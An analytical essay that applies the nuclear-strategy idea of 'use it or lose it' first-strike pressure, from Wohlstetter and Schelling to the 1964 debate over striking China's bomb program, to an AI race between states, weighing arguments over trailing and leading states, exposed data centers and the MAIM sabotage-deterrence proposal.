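# "Use it or lose it": the pressure to strike first over a short-lived AI advantage

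## What does "use it or lose it" mean in nuclear strategy?

In nuclear strategy, "use it or lose it" is the pressure on a government to fire its weapons early because an enemy attack may soon destroy them. The pressure is greatest when a weapon is both powerful and easy to destroy. For example, a country might keep its long-range missiles above ground at a few bases whose locations its enemy knows. If its leaders wait out an attack, they may have nothing left to fire, whereas firing first may destroy the enemy's missiles on the ground. The enemy's leaders can follow the same reasoning, which gives them a motive to hit the bases before the missiles launch. Both governments become quicker to fire, even if neither wants a war.

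Strategists use the term crisis stability for the opposite condition, in which neither side gains by attacking first, even when it fears that war is near. The idea took shape in the late 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs and were building intercontinental missiles to carry them. Many people thought these weapons alone ruled out a major war, because each side could destroy the other.

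Albert Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the US Air Force had created, thought this was badly wrong. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he argued that people were counting the weapons a country had before an attack when they should have been counting those it would have left afterward. One journalist had written that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten stood at separate sites in extremely strong shelters, the odds of one surviving such an attack were about one in a million. A country needs second-strike capability, which means forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate with devastating effect.

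Wohlstetter listed six hurdles, and a retaliatory force must clear all of them to deter an attack. It has to run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses there, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

Wohlstetter's worst case was Thor and Jupiter, two types of missile that the United States was about to station in Europe. They would be close to Soviet forces, with very little warning of an attack and, if press reports were right, no blast-resistant shelters. Liquid oxygen could not be stored in them for long, so crews could not keep them ready to launch. They were unlikely to survive long enough to retaliate, but they were close enough to destroy Soviet forces in a surprise attack, and a Soviet planner could reasonably conclude that this was their purpose. Wohlstetter warned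 that a force able to strike first but unable to retaliate would tend to provoke a general war.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) illustrated the danger with an example. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, and so on. Either might then shoot in self-defense, even though the other would only have shot for the same reason.

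Some arithmetic shows when fear of this kind is enough to start a war. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a government values peace at 0, striking first at −60 and suffering the enemy's first strike at −100. Going first is terrible, but 40 points less terrible than going second. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy will attack if the government waits. Then:

- waiting is worth −100 × *p*, since it costs 100 if the attack comes and nothing if it does not;
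- striking first is worth −60 whatever the enemy had in mind.

The two are equal when *p* is 0.6, so the government does better to strike if the chance of being attacked is above 60% and to wait if it is lower.

Now suppose the enemy moves its missiles to places where they would survive. A first strike no longer prevents much of the retaliation, so its value falls to, say, −95, and the threshold rises to 95%. By protecting its own missiles, the enemy has made the government much less likely to strike first. This is why Schelling thought each side should want the other's weapons to be secure. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

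The example takes *p* as given, but the burglar story is about how *p* gets so high. Schelling wanted to know whether mutual fear alone could raise it between two players who calculate correctly. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each player, simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack *h*, and suffering one −*h*. Each player also has some known chance of attacking when he shouldn't, through irrationality or accident. A player should attack once the other's chance of doing this exceeds 1 − *h*, which is one half when *h* is 0.5.

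He found, a little surprisingly, that the two sides' fears do not make each other worse. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake, both see that waiting is still best, and the danger stays at 20%. If each has an 80% chance, both attack at once. There is no outcome in between. Unless the basic danger is enough by itself to make somebody shoot, neither side has anything further to fear.

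I doubt that many governments in a crisis resemble these players, who know each other's odds exactly and know that they are known.

A nervous person does not calculate like this, and Schelling showed that nervousness brings the spiral back. If I am frightened, I am more likely to shoot. You see this and become frightened too, which makes both of us more likely to shoot. He also found that warning systems can produce the spiral even when nobody is nervous.

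### Launch on warning and false alarms

The operators of a warning system can miss a real bomber, or they can mistake a seagull for one and start a war. For a given budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A government that grows more afraid of attack will tell its operators to act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it attacks by mistake. Its rival now has more to fear and does the same. Each step is rational, but both sides end up in more danger than if they had agreed to wait for stronger evidence. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because neither side can observe how long the other's commanders will wait.

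Launch on warning is the extreme case of this problem. Under this policy, a country fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an incoming attack, before the warheads land. This is a cheap way to deal with vulnerable missiles, because the attacker would hit empty silos. But an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive, so leaders have minutes to decide whether the warning is real.

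Bombers allow more room for error than missiles because they can turn back after takeoff. Wohlstetter described the US Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers took off on a serious but ambiguous warning and turned back unless they received a specific order to continue, so they would come home even if the radio failed during a false alarm. Leaders can't reliably call back a missile, so Wohlstetter expected them to demand much clearer evidence before firing one. But leaders whose missiles are vulnerable to attack may not have time to get that evidence.

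On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the sensors.

### Forces that can wait

The more lasting remedy is to build forces that lose little by waiting. The standard example is a missile submarine that the enemy cannot find, because its crew can wait through an attack or a doubtful warning and still retaliate. Schelling argued that Americans should welcome Soviet submarines of this kind too. The US Navy had to look for a way to detect submarines, in case the Soviets found one first, but he thought Americans should hope the search failed.

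Submarines have weaknesses too. Wohlstetter pointed out that an enemy might jam their communications or destroy the command centers that send the order to fire. The small missiles they carried in his day would also have done less damage to a population in good shelters.

Having more missiles can also reduce the pressure to strike first, contrary to the usual intuition about arms races. Schelling imagined that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy needs a little over 200 to bring it below 100. Against 400 the enemy needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. At the higher numbers, neither side has to panic about falling slightly behind. The example relies on a very simple model of a missile duel, and Schelling did not offer it as a general case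 for building more weapons, but it shows why a disarmament treaty that left each side with a few exposed missiles could make war more likely.

De-alerting lengthens the interval between a decision to fire and the launch, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. This gives officials time to discover a false alarm. But weapons in storage may be easier to destroy, and a government that hurries to put them back on alert during a crisis can look as if it is preparing to attack. De-alerting is therefore safest for a country whose other forces could survive a first strike.

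The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses. A full-scale attack would overwhelm a modest defense, but that defense might stop the few missiles that a victim had left after a first strike. A government with such a defense therefore has more reason to strike first, and its rival has more reason to fear that it will. The treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. With defenses this limited, retaliation remained almost certain, which made a first strike close to suicidal. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

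Schelling's analysis suggests an exception for defenses around the missiles themselves. Even an imperfect defense can make an attack pointless if it saves a good part of the retaliatory force, whereas an even chance of survival is little comfort to the people of Chicago. The treaty left some room for defending missiles by allowing one of the two permitted sites to protect silos.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

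These remedies mostly address preemptive attack, which a government makes because it believes that the enemy is about to attack. In a preventive attack, a government strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger or more dangerous later, even if the rival has no plan to attack. It stands to lose the chance to strike while an attack can still succeed. A country that has not yet built missiles cannot protect itself from such an attack by hiding them at sea.

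In the early 1960s, American officials debated a preventive attack on China's nuclear program, although people often called it "preemptive." President John F. Kennedy talked about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities, according to his arms control director. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later dismissed all this as talk. But *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) used declassified documents to show that officials began contingency plans for air attacks, considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan, and approached the Soviet Union about joint action. Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

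The most careful case against attacking China's nuclear facilities came from Robert Johnson (1964), in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, a study for the State Department. He accepted that the opportunity to attack was shrinking and that, militarily, an earlier attack would be better. Once China had a stockpile, the United States would have to attack airfields and missile sites as well as factories, and other countries would increasingly accept China as a nuclear power.

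Johnson still advised against an attack. It would put the facilities out of operation for perhaps four or five years at best, and then the United States would face the same choice again in worse circumstances. A lasting result would require destroying research laboratories, which aerial photographs could not identify, and probably killing the scientists. No one could be sure of having found all the production sites either. Above all, Johnson thought that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. China would remain far weaker than the United States and would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first, because it would not accept its own destruction.

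A Pentagon office disagreed, warning in October 1964 that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. Burr (2014) called this forecast an outlier in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*. President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers had already opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone at a meeting on September 15, which Burr and Richelson (2001) documented in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. They remained open to acting with the Soviets, who were not interested. Johnson also faced an election and did not want a war with China.

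China tested its bomb on October 16, 1964. American analysts had expected a plutonium device and were surprised that it used enriched uranium, from a plant they had thought was not yet far enough along. Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, since China did not attack its neighbors under the bomb's protection. That judgment is easier to make in hindsight, but Robert Johnson had predicted much the same caution before the test. He and the Pentagon office disagreed mainly about how China would behave once it had the bomb.

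## Who could lose what in an AI race, and why would that tempt them to strike?

In an AI race, a government could lose its lead or its chance to stop a rival's. The stakes look high because the race could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, would probably come first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons."

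"Use it or lose it" describes the resulting pressure well, though writers on AI often use other terms. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns of a perceived "imperative to strike first," while Karl Mueller of RAND writes about preventive attack. Both contributed to a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The phrase also conflates three situations, in which a government is behind in the race, is ahead, or owns data centers that an enemy could destroy.

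### The trailing state

A trailing state may attack because it expects its rival's lead to become permanent. The usual reason for expecting this is that AI can help build better AI. A country with better systems could use them to speed up its AI research, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time essay by the proposers of the MAIM deterrence regime, describes such a growing lead as a national security emergency for everyone else.

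In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call the worst fear "trampling", which means that the leading country would use its AI to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that AI will make this possible, but a government that expected trampling might risk even nuclear war to prevent it.

The leading country could promise not to dominate the others, but the promise would be hard to believe. Other countries' power constrains it today, and superintelligence might remove that constraint. It might also get new leaders, or its current leaders might change their minds. As Patell and Guest point out, an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it was strong enough.

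So a trailing state has a case for attacking only if the lead is large enough to threaten its survival or independence. The lead must also last, because a state that expects to catch up in two years can put up with being behind. An attack now must stop the rival or seriously delay it, and must be much more likely to work than a later one. Brundage thinks the time to act could be very short, since AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. He calls the result "preemptive war," although it would really be preventive.

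China is more likely to be the trailing state, and its leaders may not be tempted to strike. Mueller suggests they might let American companies do the pioneering work, steal the results, and try to put them to better use. Bombing the laboratories would then be counterproductive. The United States could also be the one tempted to strike. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the United States should consider striking Chinese data centers if a surprise breakthrough put China close to AGI.

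### A closing window in numbers

A made-up example shows how much depends on timing. Suppose a trailing state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival's project is a real threat, and that it will know for certain next year. If the threat is real and nobody stops it, the trailing state loses 100 units. If the state attacks, it loses 40 units, and the attack has a 90% chance of working.

If the government attacks now, it loses 40 for certain. There is also a 5% chance that the threat is real and the attack fails, which adds an expected loss of 5, for a total of 45. If the government waits, it has to attack only if the threat turns out to be real, which happens half the time. The attack and its possible failure then bring an expected loss of 50, so the average loss from waiting is 25, and waiting is clearly better.

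Now suppose that by next year the rival will have moved its project into bunkers, so that an attack would work only 10% of the time. The government would lose 40 by attacking then and would probably fail, so it would do better to accept the damage. Waiting therefore means a 50% chance of losing 100, or an average loss of 50, while attacking now means an average loss of 45. Attacking now is better, even though the threat is no more likely or harmful than before, because the government will soon lose its chance to attack effectively.

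The government attacks now instead of waiting if an attack next year would have less than a 50% chance of working, even though there is also a 50% chance that its target is not dangerous.

The result is fragile, though, as the last two rows of this table show.

| Assumptions | Average cost of attacking now | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| An attack next year works 90% of the time | 45 | 25 |
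| An attack next year works 10% of the time | 45 | 50 |
| An attack next year works 10% of the time, and any attack costs 60 | 65 | 50 |
| An attack next year works 10% of the time, and a successful attack only halves the damage | 67.5 | 50 |

A closing window therefore isn't enough to make a strike worthwhile. The attacker's losses also have to be fairly small, and the attack's effects have to last. In 1964, Robert Johnson advised against attacking China's nuclear facilities because he doubted that an attack would meet similar conditions.

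### The leading state

A leading state, by contrast, comes under pressure because it expects its lead to be brief. It may try to benefit from the lead before rivals catch up, or attack them to stop them from catching up.

Leads in technology have usually been temporary. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND researchers describe competing views on whether rivals may catch up through investment and imitation or AGI may let the leader entrench itself permanently. In an article of the same title, they note that Britain lost its monopoly on machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors. They also note that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, although a rival can match a model without matching the economic gains from it.

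Theft could end a lead even faster. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Brundage wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were far from ready to keep sophisticated government hackers out.

How a government would use a short lead is less clear. In *Winning Arms Races*, Gwern imagines the United States with AGI and China a year behind. The United States could hack Chinese AI programs as hard as possible short of nuclear war, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes on China, license the technology to China, or enjoy a year of 10% growth, but none of these is an obvious way to win.

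Turning AI into military power also takes time. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Brundage and Mueller, points out that an idea has to go through engineering, production and training before it can be used in war. He thinks the first country to use AGI on the battlefield might be able to seize some marginal territory, but not conquer a nuclear power. Mueller expects countries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely into their economies and armed forces. If so, a one-year lead might end before the leading country could do much with it.

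A leader is therefore tempted to exploit a lead only if it is large enough to be useful and short-lived enough to put the leader in a hurry. An attack meant to preserve the lead also has to destroy whatever would let the rival catch up. Missiles can destroy chips, but they can't destroy every stolen copy of the weights or make Chinese scientists forget what they know. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and never attacked the Soviet Union to keep it.

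The trailing state may fear that the lead will be permanent, while the leading state fears that it will be brief. They can't both be right, but both could still act on their fears. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead. The paper adds that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

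### The owner of exposed data centers

The owner of vulnerable data centers faces the situation closest to the original nuclear case. It expects an attack and might rush to finish its AI system, or put an unfinished one to work, before the attack comes. It might instead strike the forces it expects its rival to use. Mueller lists such a strike among the ways to protect an AI industry, and warns that one between the United States and China could trigger a major war.

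In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers. The strikes show that data centers can be hit, but they are weaker evidence that governments will bomb them to win an AI race, because Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli campaign against it.

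For this owner, the size of the lead matters less than the time left before the attack. Rushing helps only if the system is nearly ready and would protect its owner almost as soon as it was running, for example by defending military networks. For rushing to help, the attack must also threaten something the owner could not quickly replace. Striking first also requires assuming that the strike would remove most of the danger, which is a strong assumption when the rival could use hackers, saboteurs and assassins as well as missiles.

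### How far the missile comparison holds

A country can fire its missiles within minutes of detecting an attack, but it can't do the same with a data center. If it loses the data center, it still has its nuclear and conventional forces. Launch on warning therefore has no real equivalent in an AI race, except perhaps for a country that relied on an AI system for cyberattacks and could run it in only a few places.

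Engineers can also copy model weights, which nobody can do with a warhead. If they keep copies at several sites, a finished model can survive the loss of the data center that trained it. Copies help less while a model is still in training, and they are useless without chips to run them. More copies also give spies more chances to steal one.

A country can replace destroyed chips and data centers, so an attack on hardware mostly delays its AI work. That delay would hardly be worth a war in a slow competition, but in a close race where leads compound, losing a year might mean losing the race, and the owner could fear it almost as much as permanent destruction. The comparison with missiles fits best when the race is close, the system is unfinished, and most of the chips are in a few places.

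This also suggests a remedy similar to the one for missiles. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry and proposes making the American AI industry more resilient. An owner who can ride out an attack has less reason to rush or to strike first.

### The Manhattan Trap

The trailing state's fears are a problem for anyone who wants to race. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs that motivate such a race also make it self-defeating.

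They argue that racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That requires a sudden jump in capability and a way to undermine nuclear deterrence. Governments must also understand this and put their own survival first. But then China's government would also understand it, see an American project as a threat to its existence, and have reason to attack the data centers and chip factories before the project was complete. A shorter version, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), says that China would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action. China might try cyberattacks or a limited strike, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

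Better security would not solve the problem. If spies can steal the weights, China keeps up and the United States gains little by racing. Security strict enough to stop them would take away a peaceful way for China to catch up, giving it more reason to attack. It would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and don't think much of any of them:

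- China might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- The United States might hide its progress. But its energy use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers would probably give it away.
- China might leave the American project alone because it thought it could win. But the race would then have to be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

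This is a good argument against people who accept its premises, but someone who expects AI to spread gradually, like the technologies of the Industrial Revolution, can reject them and has much less reason to race or to attack. The argument also moves rather quickly from China having a reason to attack to an attack being a serious risk. In the example above, raising the losses from an attack from 40 to 60 made waiting better even as the window closed, and a war with a nuclear power could bring far greater losses. A limited strike would be less damaging, but only if Washington agreed to keep the conflict limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that fell behind regularly went to war, but its players did not face the losses of a real war.

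### Rushing out an unsafe system

A government that fears losing can also respond by taking less care over the safety of its own AI. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Each then has an incentive to launch an unfinished system to beat its rival. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that a country or company facing competitors with superintelligence may have to deploy its own or lose.

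In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, with human survival at stake. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build its own.

Losing control of the AI would kill the winner of the race too, which gives each racer a reason to weigh that risk. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a 25% chance of losing control would be enough to make building the worse choice. The Lowy article therefore goes too far in arguing that ignoring the risk is rational because everyone shares the danger and only the winner gets the prize.

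A race is likely to raise that chance. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves little time to work out how to control it. Competition also weakens companies' precautions. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if others did.

The 20% chance can also change, because what China does depends partly on what it expects the United States to do. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both sides get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold assumes a solo victory is worth only 2. A government that expected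 to win safely might value it at more than 10, and then it would race whatever its rival did.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a game model, in which shrinking the winner's advantage can make a mutual pause stable. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side can be sure there is a race to win. When both sides are sure it is possible and neither fears catastrophe enough, the laggard becomes desperate and the leader overconfident.

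The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her essay for the 2025 collection that the main danger would be a long period before AGI arrives in which governments are unsure what their rivals have already built, because they would be more likely to misjudge each other. She thinks faster and more open progress might be safer. Brundage disagrees, because he expects speed to lead to corner-cutting and crises.

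## Does MAIM weaken the pressure to strike first or add to it?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to turn the temptation to attack a rival's AI project into a deterrent. Governments would threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance and accept that rivals could do the same to theirs. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

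The authors call MAIM the default condition because they think states would behave this way without any agreement. States that fear being dominated by a rival, or killed by an AI that the rival cannot control, would have a motive to stop the rival's project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that they would also have the means. The data centers that train the best models are too big and too hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

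The attacks would form an escalation ladder. A state would begin with spying, move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and only later bomb data centers or attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

The paper also suggests ways to make MAIM more stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable, and would agree on inspections so that nobody bombs a data center that only runs a chatbot. Companies would build in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Governments would also avoid hardening AI projects against damage, theft or sabotage when a rival might see it as a drastic escalation.

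Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the MAIM paper blurs its prediction with its recommendations. Governments might well sabotage each other's AI projects, as the paper predicts, even if the escalation ladder and inspections it recommends did little to prevent a war.

### Attacking too early

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that no obvious event marks when a rival's AI becomes dangerous. Each government would watch the other's research with near-paranoia and might attack after misreading what it saw. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their warning about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

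Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection applies to racing to superintelligence in general. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push governments toward early attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They think the ladder and the talks at least give a frightened government something to try before war.

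That's a fair answer if governments would attack anyway, but it is less convincing if they wouldn't. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja want this to change so that governments can justify sabotage more easily. But once a government has prepared the means of attack, announced that it will use them and persuaded its public that this is self-defense, it is also more likely to attack on a false alarm.

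### Watching the wrong things

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold explained why false alarms are likely. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are harder to see. DeepSeek's cheap model surprised American officials in January 2025, for example, and counting chips would not have warned them. American analysts might also make the opposite mistake if they saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and concluded that it was making a bid for superintelligence.

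AI development is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough may come faster than analysts can interpret it. Each government would have a reason to spread false information that made its own program look less advanced. Spying might raise tensions, because an agent who checks on a rival's progress can also steal its secrets. Arnold thinks spying is currently easier for China, since American companies are poorly protected and Chinese ones are hard to infiltrate. He fears that if leaders expect a rival to attack once it thinks they are close to a breakthrough, they will attack first, like Schelling's homeowner and burglar.

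Hendrycks and Khoja propose verification as the remedy, including AI-assisted inspections of data centers and ways to confirm where chips are. They think governments will not accept such measures without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writing in a personal capacity, had already pointed out that this plan is circular. A state would threaten to attack a dangerous project unless its rival let inspectors in, but it needs those inspectors to tell when a project is dangerous, and the threat isn't believable unless it can. It could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but he expects the rival to resist this as blackmail. The reply does not really solve the problem, because even though pressure might well bring inspectors in eventually,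 until then governments would be making threats while only partly able to tell which projects are dangerous.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and judge that MAIM clearly lacks four of them. The four are that an attack is unmistakable, that the victim can see it coming, that the victim knows who launched it, and that everyone understands what happens next. Wildeford and Delaney are unsure whether MAIM has the other three, which are that the means of retaliation survive a first strike, that retaliation succeeds, and that governments keep control of their weapons.

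Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is meant to work by preemption, like American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, rather than by retaliation. (Strictly, most of these attacks would be preventive rather than preemptive.) A state therefore doesn't need second-strike capability to sabotage a rival's project, and the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it.

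This answers the points about attribution and surviving a first strike, but not the problems of recognizing a dangerous project and being able to stop it. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, conceded that limited visibility and unreliable attacks make MAIM less stable than MAD. The comparison with Iran isn't comforting either, because Iran could not do the same to the United States, and the two countries were at war by the following spring.

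Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas states enforce MAIM by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM rests on preemption, which avoids Wildeford and Delaney's objection but leaves MAIM open to Mazarr's.

Covert sabotage is the kind of attack least likely to start a war, but it may also be the worst at conveying a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say attacks early on the escalation ladder can show a rival that it has crossed a line. But if the rival's engineers mistake the sabotage for a hardware fault, their government won't know it has been warned.

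They also defend leaving some red lines vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the US power grid. Delaney's later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries, which show some restraint even though Russia doesn't know exactly what would get a plane shot down.

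These examples show that a vague threat can deter. But Russia can keep its planes at home, and anyone can refrain from attacking a power grid. A country with an AI industry improves its models every month, and it can't tell from a vague red line where to stop.

### Why stop, if sabotage costs no more?

Rehman and colleagues also argued that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to halt its AI program. The state loses the program whether it halts or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

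Suppose, for illustration, that a successful AI project is worth 100 to a state and halting the project is worth 0. Let *q* be the chance that rivals stop the project, and let *c* be the further damage they do to the state if they stop it. The expected value of racing is then 100 × (1 − *q*) − *c* × *q*.

- If *c* is 0, racing beats halting even when rivals have a 99% chance of stopping the project.
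- If *c* is 25, the state races unless that chance is above 80%.
- If *c* is 100, it races unless the chance is above 50%.

So the threat has to be nearly certain to work, or the attackers have to do a lot of other damage. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be that reliable. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it. Attacking things other than AI would raise *c* but also make a wider war more likely.

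Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if a state races anyway. The threat of sabotage could steer that state toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. If it continued despite repeated warnings, its rivals would know its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps." This response concedes a good deal, because those next steps sound like war, which MAIM was supposed to prevent.

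Delaney suggests a better answer, which is a mutual slowdown. If China were worried enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably also agree to limit its own in return for an American slowdown. A state that halts as part of a bargain keeps its position relative to its rival, so halting might be worth 40 instead of 0. A chance of sabotage above 60% would then deter it from continuing, even with *c* at 0. But each side would have to trust that the other had really stopped, which again requires verification.

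Delaney gives MAIM about a 25% chance of slowing AI by six months or more. He gets this by multiplying three estimates:

- a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless;
- a 60% chance that China would then attack effectively enough to cause the delay;
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

These are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney assumes they are largely independent. The 25% includes delays caused by actual attacks, so it isn't the chance of a peaceful outcome.

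### The reward for finishing first

Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could use it to prevent the attack. MAIM threatens projects only while they are unfinished, so it gives their owners a reason to finish quickly and in secret. Owners of exposed data centers already face this pressure, and a public threat of sabotage would increase it.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this directly. Their closest argument is that protecting a project takes a lot of time and effort, so a state that sprints must leave itself exposed. Rivals could start with minor sabotage as soon as they noticed the sprint and escalate if it continued. This works against a sprint that lasts a year, but one that lasts a few weeks would end while governments were still arguing about the intelligence reports.

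### The hardening dilemma

Leaving data centers exposed eases the pressure to strike first in one way. As in the closing-window example, a state that knows it can still stop a project later has less reason to act on doubtful evidence today. This is the best argument for agreeing not to harden them.

The owner, meanwhile, must leave one of its most valuable industries open to attack, and it may be unable to tell whether a rival is patiently watching or preparing to strike. It then has a reason to rush or to attack the rival's forces first.

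Hardening would reassure the owner, but it takes time and is difficult to hide, so the rival can see during construction that it is losing its chance to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which hardened its projects while ignoring warnings and refusing talks would confirm its belligerent intentions. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that a country could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data center.

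But a government may want to protect its data centers for ordinary reasons. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in March 2026, wanting some protection hardly shows that a government plans to dominate the world. Computer security raises the same problem. Delaney notes that someone who favored MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into AI projects and disrupt them without missiles. But "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and a company can't easily leave its systems open to Chinese intelligence while keeping everyone else out.

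The nuclear remedy for first-strike pressure, protecting weapons so they can survive an attack, does not apply neatly to AI. Secure missiles can wait, but a secure AI project can keep improving until it threatens the rival. An agreement not to harden AI projects may resemble the ABM Treaty, but it would require the AI projects themselves to stay vulnerable under MAIM, whereas the treaty kept both countries vulnerable to forces that could survive an attack.

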